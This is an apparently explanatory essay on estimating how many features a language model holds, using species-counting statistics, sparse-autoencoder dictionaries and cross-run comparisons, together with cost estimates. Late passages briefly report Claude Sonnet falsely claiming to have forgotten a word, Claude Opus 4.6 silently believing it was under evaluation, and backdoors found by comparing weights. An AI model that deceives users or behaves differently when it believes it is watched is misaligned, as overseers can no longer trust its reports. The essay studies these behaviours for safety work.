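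Chao's bound is exact only if all species are equally common, and it can be far too low. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Six different answers appear: three of them once, two twice and one eight times. Another 21 possible answers, each with a probability of 1%, never appear. The Good–Turing estimate of their total probability is 3/15, or 0.20, close to the true 0.21. But Chao's estimate of the number of missing answers is only 2.25, although 21 are missing.

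### Forecasting a second expedition

Corbet's question was how many new species a second expedition would find. If it lasts t times as long as the first, it finds a species that the first one missed with probability e^−λ(1 − e^−tλ). Expanding the second factor as a power series turns this into

tλe^−λ − t²λ²e^−λ/2 + t³λ³e^−λ/6 − …

Summed over all species, the terms are the expected values of ts₁, t²s₂, t³s₃ and so on. The Good–Toulmin forecast is therefore

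ts₁ − t²s₂ + t³s₃ − t⁴s₄ + …

For another two years, t = 1, so the forecast adds the species caught an odd number of times and subtracts those caught an even number of times. Orlitsky and colleagues reprint Corbet's table, which goes up to 15 catches. In it, 255 species have odd counts and 180 have even ones, so the forecast is

255 − 180 = 75 new species.

The table includes 435 species, and each one adds or subtracts 1, so the random error is roughly the square root of 435, or 21.

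The forecast becomes unreliable for longer expeditions because the powers of t grow quickly. For another four years, t = 2, and the same 15 counts predict 8,388 new species. Leaving out the six species caught 15 times changes the forecast to −188,220.

Efron and Thisted found a way to reduce the influence of the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues show that it is equivalent to cutting off the series at a random point and averaging over the possible cutoffs. Errors from different cutoffs tend to have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. In the version Orlitsky and colleagues recommend, the forecast for t = 2 is the average result of flipping a fair coin a fixed number of times and keeping as many terms as there are heads. For Corbet's counts, this average is 104 new species with four flips and 121 with five. Orlitsky and colleagues' formula for the number of flips suggests four or five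 for a collection of this size, depending on rounding.

In 1976, Efron and Thisted asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct. Of these distinct words, 14,376 occur once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted forecast that the same amount of newly discovered writing would contain about 11,430 new words, and concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more words than he used. Chao's bound for the same counts is about 23,800 unseen words.

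A 429-word poem that a scholar attributed to Shakespeare in 1985 provided a small test of this method. The estimated missing mass of the known works is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, so the poem should contain about seven new words, and Thisted and Efron found nine.

### How far a forecast can reach

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that reliable forecasts are possible for up to about log n times the original sample, where n is the sample size, and that no method can do much better for every distribution. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is 6.9 times the original for a sample of a thousand and 13.8 times for a sample of a million, so a thousand times more data only doubles the multiple.

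*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed forecast to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what its answers show. It extrapolates from a sample of about 100,000 to one 100 times as large, and treats the result as an estimate of the model's total knowledge. The general guarantee doesn't cover this estimate, because the logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, well below 100.

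The total number of kinds is harder still to estimate. Suppose Malaya had a billion more species, each with a one in 10²⁰ chance of being the next catch. No realistic expedition would find any of them, and Corbet's counts would look the same. Methods for estimating a total therefore assume a known minimum frequency. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one could discover from how much one will discover in a given time. For features, the first question is whether the catalogue is finite, and the second is how much a larger effort would add to it.

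Forecasts can reach further if we assume the shape of the tail. Suppose frequencies follow an endless power law, pᵢ ∝ i^-(1+α) with α above 0. After n observations, we have probably seen the kinds that we expect to occur at least once, which are those with npᵢ of about 1 or more. Their number grows as

n^(1/(1+α)).

This is called Heaps' law when the kinds are words. If the power law continues without end, the number of distinct kinds keeps growing, and the table shows how quickly it would grow.

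| α | Exponent 1/(1+α) | Growth when the sample doubles | Growth when the sample is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.9 times | 640 times |
| 0.34 | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 170 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 times | 32 times |

The first two values of α are the ends of the range suggested by how language models improve with size.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a simple way to measure the exponent c. If the number of distinct kinds, D, grows as n^c, where n is the number of observations, then each new observation adds cD/n kinds on average. The Good–Turing estimate of this rate is s₁/n, where s₁ is the number of kinds seen only once, so c = s₁/D. Eriksson uses this ratio to make forecasts and proves error bounds for them under the power-law assumption.

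For Shakespeare, the share is 14,376/31,534, or 0.456, which corresponds to α of about 1.2. The power law then predicts about 11,700 new words in an equal amount of further writing, close to Efron and Thisted's estimate of 11,430. But for a thousand times as much further writing, it predicts a vocabulary of about 740,000 words, far more than one person could plausibly know, so a power law that fits the observed range can still fail far beyond it.

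Real texts show such a departure. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of texts of roughly 100,000 to a billion words in several languages. Vocabulary grew more slowly than text length. The growth exponent never rose as the texts got longer, and at the greatest lengths it was falling in every language. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) uses one formula to derive both power-law growth while the sample is small compared with the whole system and a plateau once the sample includes even the rarest kinds. If the system is large enough, an observer never reaches the plateau and can't distinguish the system's vocabulary from an infinite one.

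### When one observation shows many kinds

A token can activate dozens of features, whereas a butterfly belongs to only one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where one observation can have many features. Each observation contains feature i with probability pᵢ. Unlike species probabilities, these don't have to add up to 1. Their sum is the average number of features per observation, which corresponds to L0.

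The estimate is still s₁/n, where n is the number of observations and s₁ is the number of features that appeared in exactly one of them. It is now the expected number of new features in the next observation, so it can be greater than 1. If 50,000 features each appeared on exactly one of 10 million tokens, we would expect 0.005 new features on the next token, or about one every 200 tokens. Ayed and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks at the best possible rate. They suggest using it to decide when to stop collecting data, for example in genetics, where one genome contains many variants.

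Their model treats features as independent, which is unrealistic for features like "greyhound" and "dog". Eriksson drops this assumption and requires only that the sets of features be independent of each other and no larger than a fixed size. Some limit on size is necessary because if all the animals in a region lived in one cave, an expedition would find either all of them or none, and we could not predict which from any count.

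A TopK dictionary satisfies the size limit, since at most k latents are active on a token. Independence is more doubtful, because neighbouring tokens usually come from the same text and concern the same subject. We could treat whole documents as the observations instead, but with k = 64, a 1,000-token document could activate up to 64,000 different latents, so the size limit would be much looser and the guarantees weaker.

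### Why counting over tokens doesn't work

Templeton and colleagues wrote in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet that they had no estimate of how many features there were or "how we'd know we got all of them". The most obvious way to apply the butterfly methods is to count how many tokens each latent fires on, then use the number of latents that fired on only one or two tokens to estimate how many features are missing.

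However, these counts cover only existing latents, so a feature without a latent can't appear in them no matter how often the network uses it. The "unseen species" would be latents that have not fired yet, and the researcher already knows the total number of latents.

A dictionary of limited width also lacks the rare latents that the estimators depend on. Suppose a dictionary has latents for a network's million most common features, each active at least once in a million tokens on average. In a sample of 100 million tokens, each latent would fire at least about 100 times, and practically none would fire exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would be zero, whether the network had a million features or a hundred billion.

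The methods could still show how much of the high share of dead latents came from too short a test. About 22 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary didn't fire in a test sample of 10 million tokens. A Good–Toulmin forecast could use the number of latents that fired once, twice, three times and so on to estimate how many of those 22 million would fire in another 10 million tokens.

### Counting across dictionaries

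Another approach is to treat each training run as a sample and each latent as one observation of a feature. A feature that one run misses may turn up in another. No published study appears to have applied unseen-species estimators to dictionary features in this way, so the calculations below only illustrate the method and are not reliable estimates.

With two runs, the simplest method is capture–recapture. An ecologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and sees what share of a second catch is marked. If 30% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 30% of the fish in the lake.

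Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30% of their latents. If each dictionary contained a random 30% of the features, the total would be 131,072/0.30, or about 437,000.

This calculation assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. If each run independently finds feature i with probability rᵢ, each dictionary contains the sum of rᵢ features on average, and two dictionaries share the sum of rᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the first sum divided by the second is at most the true number of features, so unequal probabilities lower the estimate. Artefacts raise it, because a latent that corresponds to no feature adds to the size of a dictionary but rarely to the overlap. The table shows four situations that would produce the observed 30%.

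| What each dictionary contains | True number of features |
|---|---|
| Only real features, all equally easy to find | 437,000 |
| Only real features, with 40,000 found in 95% of runs and the rest in 3.5% | 2.7 million |
| Half real features, all equally easy to find, and half artefacts | 109,000 |
| Only artefacts among the unmatched latents | 39,000 |

The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest, and two runs can't show which is closest to the truth.

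### Totals that rise with width

The estimate also depends on how wide the dictionaries are. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of dictionaries for Gemini Embedding 2 that differed only in their seeds. The last column shows capture–recapture estimates based on their results.

| Width | Latents shared by two seeds | Capture–recapture total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 558 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 4,707 |
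| 32,768 | 17,856 | 60,133 |

The total from the narrowest dictionaries is less than a sixth of the number of latents that the two dictionaries of width 4,096 share. Dictionaries of width 512 consistently miss rarer features, so more seeds at that width would hardly help. If the method measured the number of features in the embedding model, the three totals would be about the same. They seem to estimate only how many features training can find at each width, and the estimate of 437,000 for Llama probably has the same limitation.

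The estimated totals show no sign of levelling off, though three widths are too few to establish a trend. The totals are 1.09, 1.15 and 1.84 times the width, so the estimated number of missing features grew faster than the dictionaries did. Rarer features or a growing share of artefacts could explain this.

### What more than two runs reveal

With more runs, we can test whether all features are equally easy to find. Among Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries, two runs shared 42% of their latents. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in a run, a feature found in one run would have about a 1% chance (0.58⁸) of being absent from the other eight. But about 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine runs. Some features must therefore be much more likely to appear than others, or many of these latents must be artefacts.

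The method of Ayed and colleagues can be used to estimate how many new latents a tenth run would find. About 103,000 latents appeared in exactly one of the nine dictionaries, so another run should add about 103,000/9, or 11,500, that none of the nine contained. Training a tenth dictionary would test this forecast, though it covers latents rather than features.

The share of latents unique to one run also seemed to level off above zero. If it did, each new run would add at least a fixed number of latents, and the total would grow without limit. A finite list of features can't produce this pattern, because repeated runs would eventually find everything that training can find. An endless supply of rare features could produce it, but so could random artefacts. Nine runs are too few to show what value the share approaches.

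Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to having suitable data, with their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, but they did not estimate the total number of features. One could estimate it from a single dictionary by weighting each latent by 1/r, where r is the probability that it reappears in another run, and summing the weights. A latent that appears in one run out of 20 then counts as 20 features, because any one run finds only about a twentieth of such features.

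The stable latents, about 52% of the dictionary, would stand for about 9,000 features. The 1,600 unstable latents, about 10% of the dictionary, each reappear in at most 5% of runs, so they would stand for at least 32,000 features, or about 160,000 if they typically reappeared in 1% of runs. Most of the estimated total therefore comes from the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many of these are different descriptions of the same subspaces, in which case it would be a mistake to count them as separate features.

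### A study that could work

A useful study would begin with artificial data, where researchers can compare the estimates with the true number of features. They could train many dictionaries of several widths on *SynthSAEBench* and see whether the estimated total settles near the true count of 16,384, stays below it or keeps rising. They could also check how many of the latents that appear in only one run correspond to real features.

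For a language model, the runs should use different samples of text as well as different seeds. Otherwise, all the dictionaries could miss a feature that is scarce in their shared training data, and their agreement would make the catalogue look more complete than it is. Each sample would also need to be large enough for a dictionary to learn the rare features.

The number of runs matters more than the number of tokens used to compare them. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a 2026 study of dictionaries for a very small language model, a score comparing five dictionaries had a standard error of 0.0038 from the choice of seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of documents. Vipulanandan and colleagues also warn that estimates based on singletons can change greatly when samples are small. The log n limit is severe for runs because the natural logarithm of 96 is only 4.6, so even a study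 as large as that of Gerasimov and colleagues could support forecasts for only a few times as many runs.

Some latents are easier to find than others, and researchers could reduce the resulting error by grouping latents that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each group. Activation frequency alone would be a poor basis for the grouping, but Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from a single run, used together, ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time.

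To check for artefacts, researchers could run the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the estimated total were just as large for this copy, the estimate would be poor evidence of features the real network had learned. Researchers could also try several rules for matching latents, including one that counts a group of latents covering the same subspace as one item.

The most direct test would be to take, say, 50 runs at one width, use the first 25 to predict how many new latents the other 25 contain, and check the prediction. Researchers could then repeat the study at two and four times the width. If the network has a finite number of features within reach, the estimated totals should eventually stop rising as the dictionaries get wider. If the totals keep rising at every width, they would give a lower bound on the number of features only to the extent that the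 latents passed the checks for artefacts and splitting.

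## What the long tail implies for finishing a catalogue

Even if a network has a finite number of features, finding them all could take too much computation. Templeton and colleagues expected that a catalogue covering every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the dictionary of 16 million latents, a full map of a leading model's concepts may require "billions or trillions of features".

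### The cost of a billion latents

By the threshold rule from Anthropic's survey, a dictionary needs about a billion alive latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if each feature must appear a fixed number of times during an autoencoder's training, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation grows in proportion to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so ten times as many latents would take ten times as much data and a hundred times as much computation.

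For example, one layer of Llama-2 70B has a width of 8,192. Each latent has one direction in the encoder and one in the decoder, so it has 16,384 parameters. A billion latents would have about 16 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as the language model.

The table below also assumes that every latent stays alive, that the rarest feature in a dictionary of N latents occurs once in N tokens, and that the autoencoder must train on 1,000 occurrences of that feature. It uses the common rule of thumb that training a neural network takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By this rule, training Llama-2 70B on its 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²³ operations.

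| Latents | Dictionary parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost relative to training the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 160 billion | 10 billion | 10²² | 0.01 times |
| 100 million | 1.6 trillion | 100 billion | 10²⁴ | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion | 16 trillion | 1 trillion | 10²⁶ | 120 times |
| 1 trillion | 16,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 10³² | 120 million times |

On these assumptions, training a dictionary for one layer takes as much computation as training the whole model once the dictionary has a little under 100 million latents. Software that skips inactive latents wherever possible could reduce the dictionary's computation about sixfold, since only the encoder's first pass has to involve all of them. Even with that saving, a dictionary of a billion latents would take about 20 times as much computation as the model, and it would cover only one of Llama-2 70B's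 80 layers.

The data requirement might grow more slowly than this. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens their autoencoders needed before the error stopped improving. This number grew roughly as N^0.6 for GPT-2 and N^0.65 for GPT-4, where N is the number of latents. Their dictionary of 16 million latents was trained on 40 billion tokens, which would include about 2,500 examples of a feature that occurs once in 16 million tokens.

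If the token budget kept growing as N^0.65, a billion latents would be trained on about 590 billion tokens, which would contain about 590 examples of a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. A trillion latents would be trained on about 52 trillion tokens, which would contain about 52 examples of a feature that occurs once in a trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break at some point, because the amount of data per latent would approach zero.

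The language model also has to learn its features from examples. A concept that occurs once in a trillion tokens would have appeared about twice in Llama-2's training text. If a model needs 100 examples to form a feature, it could not form features for concepts rarer than about once in 20 billion tokens. By the threshold rule, a dictionary would then need tens of billions of latents rather than trillions. But 100 is a guess, and a model might form some features by generalizing from related examples.

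### Three possible finish lines

A researcher could try to find every feature, every feature above a chosen frequency, or enough features to explain a chosen share of the model's activations or behaviour. If the tail is heavy, these goals require very different numbers of latents.

The next table gives these numbers for an imaginary network with exactly 1 billion features, whose frequencies follow a power law. The dictionary finds the features from most to least frequent and uses one latent for each. An occurrence is one feature being active on one token. If every feature contributes equally whenever it is active, the share of occurrences covered is also the share of activation explained.

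| α | Latents to cover 90% of occurrences | Latents to cover 99% of occurrences | Latents for every feature with at least one in a billion occurrences | Latents for every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 million | 810 million | 47 million | 1 billion |
| 0.2 | 31,000 | 71 million | 7.6 million | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5,800 | 530,000 | 1 billion |

If an average token has 100 active features, one in a billion occurrences means once in 10 million tokens.

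At α = 0.5, a dictionary could explain 99% of the activation while missing more than 99.999% of the features. Under Zipf's law, where α = 0, it would need most of the features to explain the same share. Nobody knows α well, so it is hard to tell how close a dictionary is to a full list when it explains 90% of the activation.

A target for the share of activation variance explained is the easiest to check, but it may be unattainable. The formula for GPT-4's reconstruction error implies that no dictionary with 32 active latents would explain much more than 80% of the variance, so reaching 90% would require a different method.

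Targets for behaviour depend heavily on the measure, since the same GPT-4 dictionary looks nearly perfect by one measure and poor by another.

Researchers who set a frequency target can use the threshold rule to predict how wide a dictionary they need. To check whether a dictionary has reached the target, they need a list of concepts with known frequencies. They also have to choose the text in which to measure those frequencies, because a concept that is rare on the web may be common in a medical journal.

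The original hope of ruling out behaviours such as deception depends on a complete list of features, and no finite sample can confirm that a list is complete.

### Whether rare features matter less

Stopping early would be reasonable if the missing features hardly mattered. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah called extremely rare features "less important, since they're uncommon". This is true of their average effect on ordinary text. If a model lost its feature for one San Francisco coffee shop, its predictions would get worse on very few tokens.

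However, a feature's frequency in ordinary text doesn't measure how much it matters in a rare situation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) argues that rare features may represent safety risks, and that standard training overlooks them because it minimizes the average loss. A feature that is active once in a billion tokens of web text would also be active a thousand times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens a day, even if its users wrote like the web. A user can activate the feature at will by asking about the subject it represents.

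Researchers at Anthropic reported running into this problem in September 2024, when they searched for latents about biological weapons. Even their dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few that were specific to the subject. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. In the resulting dictionary, the most important latent for predicting harmful requests fired on discussions of modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the spread of viral particles. They published examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how many new latents the extra text produced.

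A feature that is rare in a dictionary's training data can be common in the model's daily use. Chat models refuse requests every day, for example, but web pages rarely contain such refusals. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on general text lacked latents for refusing requests, while dictionaries trained on chat data had them.

On the other hand, dangerous behaviour may involve common features. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Just before its answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they set this latent to twice its maximum value, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The latent came from their smallest dictionary, which had about a million. This was only one simple prompt, but a model that deceives someone about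 an obscure subject might likewise activate a common feature for deception along with rare features for the subject.

Most rare features are probably harmless, but a frequency threshold removes harmless and dangerous ones alike. So we can't be very confident that a dictionary includes a particular dangerous feature just because it is wide.

### Training on narrower text

Adding text on a chosen subject makes that subject's features less rare. Suppose a feature occurs once in a billion tokens overall, but only in one field that makes up a ten-thousandth of all text. Within that field, it occurs once in 100,000 tokens. If the threshold rule holds there too, finding it would take about 100,000 latents and, if learning it takes 1,000 examples, 100 million tokens. This would take a hundred-millionth of the computation needed to find it in general text with a billion latents.

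Even 10,000 such dictionaries, one for each field, would together need a ten-thousandth of the computation, because each latent would be trained only on its own field's text. In practice, each dictionary would have to relearn grammar and other shared features, and anyone counting features across them would have to remove the duplicates.

Muhamed and colleagues tested a version of this on Gemma 2B. They used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text similar to a 9,200-token sample of physics papers from a large web collection, and continued training an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents on the retrieved text. To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output and checked how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered many more rare tokens than one trained further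 on the whole web collection. But promoting a rare word is weaker evidence of coverage than detecting the concept it stands for.

They also changed the training loss to give more weight to passages that the dictionary reconstructs badly. For passages with losses L₁, …, L_n, the tilted loss is

(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_n))/n].

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as its parameter t approaches zero, and the largest loss as t grows. If 999 passages have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 1.004, but the tilted loss is 1.69 at t = 2 and 4.31 at t = 10. Muhamed and colleagues found that dictionaries trained with a tilted loss detected concepts better but gave less precise control over them. A large loss does not always come from a rare feature, so this method could also use latents to represent noise.

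*Resurrecting the Salmon* argues that researchers should question the effort to scale up general-purpose dictionaries. Its medical dictionaries for Gemma 2 explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general Gemma Scope ones. They included latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the catalase test, which distinguishes kinds of bacteria. Its examples of Gemma Scope latents active on medical text include ones for "often" and "get".

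The paper concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a field needs, but the results don't establish this. Explained variance can be high even when the dictionary has no features for rare diseases, and the study did not check the features against a list of medical concepts. About 94% of the study's examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the improvement may reflect the style of those questions rather than medicine.

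An existing dictionary can also be extended. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder of only 1,024 latents to predict the existing one's reconstruction error on a chosen kind of text. Adding the two outputs gives the new reconstruction. The table shows the variance explained before and after for dictionaries of two language models.

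| Text | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

Explained variance on general text changed by less than 1%. By contrast, retraining the whole Qwen dictionary on the debates raised its score on the debates to 85.0% but lowered its score on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

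These gains are weak evidence about the rarest features. About five of the 1,024 added latents were active at a time, so the average one fired on roughly one in 200 tokens of text from its domain. The first dictionary had evidently missed features that are common in Russian or chemistry because it was trained on other text. Finding the rare features within chemistry would require more latents and more chemistry text.

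All these methods also require someone to choose the subject, so they can fill a known gap in a catalogue but are unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Cheaper ways to train a wide dictionary

Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the resources a general dictionary requires. One is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each activation to one of many smaller dictionaries. With 1,000 dictionaries of a million latents each, the computation in the example for a billion latents would fall about a thousandfold, to 12% of the computation used to train Llama-2 70B. The example would still require 16 trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens. A feature that occurs in activations sent to several dictionaries would need a latent in each, so the number of latents would overstate the number of features.

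The other suggestion is to learn each feature from fewer examples, perhaps by using gradients, which measure how changes in the activations affect the model's output. If 10 examples were enough instead of 1,000, the data and computation needed would fall a hundredfold. A billion latents for one layer would then take about 1.2 times as much computation as training the model. With either suggestion, finding features a tenth as common would still take a hundred times as much computation, unless the number of experts grew too.

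### Looking for a chosen concept without a catalogue

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which splits a network into parts and works out what each does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for the parts that represent it. A finished catalogue matters mainly for reverse engineering, and two of the laboratories that trained large dictionaries have since made that goal a lower priority.

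In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to direct work on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need to inspect activations to monitor them. Both decisions concern research priorities and are not evidence of how many features exist.

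A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding one concept. For a layer of width 8,192, it has about 8,000 parameters, compared with 16 trillion for the dictionary of a billion latents. Researchers can write or generate its training examples, so the concept's frequency on the web doesn't matter.

However, each probe needs examples of its own concept, whereas one dictionary provides millions of directions to search. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to identify certain latents. They could not interpret any of the probes' directions, and most of the directions failed to steer Sonnet as intended, even where the latents succeeded. They caution that probes might do better with more examples. They also noticed a latent for internal conflict only because the dictionary already contained it, and say they might not have thought to look for it otherwise.

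In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) search a model's own neurons, which requires no training. They choose neurons by which passages activate them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The search covers the same number of neurons however rare the concept is.

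Other tools translate activations into words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic improved in October 2026, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Its readouts are tokens, so it needs no dictionary of latents, but a concept with no single-token name may be hard to recognize.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) go further in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and replace the list of latents with sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Because words combine freely, such a system could describe a particular coffee shop without a latent reserved for it.

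During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. The researchers had to support this with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Each description also covers only one activation, so even a perfect one would not show which other features the network has.

### Finding rare behaviour in the weights

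Every method that learns from activations can find a feature only if some of its text triggers that feature. A network's weights contain whatever produces a rare behaviour even when nothing triggers it, so researchers could try to split the weights, rather than the activations, into parts that each do one job. The number of weights is fixed, which limits how many independent parts there can be. But to learn what a part does, researchers would usually still want to see inputs that make the network use it, and for a rare part these would be hard to find.

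Shone and Dunlap show one way to use weights without first finding such inputs. They compared each neuron in models that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. One of their tests concerned backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A trigger might never occur in a billion tokens of ordinary text, so a dictionary trained on that text could not learn a latent for it. Comparing weights avoids this problem, but it requires access to the original model and can reveal only what the extra training changed.
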